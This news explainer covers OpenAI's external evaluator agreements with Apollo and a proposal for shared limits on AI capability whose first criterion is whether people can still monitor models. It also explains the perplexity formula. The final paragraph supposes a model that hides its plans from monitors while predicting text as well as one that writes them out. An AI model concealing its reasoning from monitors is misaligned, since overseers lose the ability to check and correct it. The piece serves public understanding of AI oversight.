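In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's promise to give them the same access as an employee. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any omissions affect what readers can conclude.

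In the most recent proposal, which InfoCom reported on 1 December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggest shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Before crossing a limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI says it has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Common rules would also help companies that take precautions, which otherwise risk losing ground to less careful rivals. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

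OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens that actually came next. If each probability is 1/8, the model's perplexity is 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that such values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Perplexity also doesn't measure how easy a model is to monitor. Two models could predict text equally well while one wrote out its plans and the other kept them hidden, so regulators would need a separate test to tell them apart.
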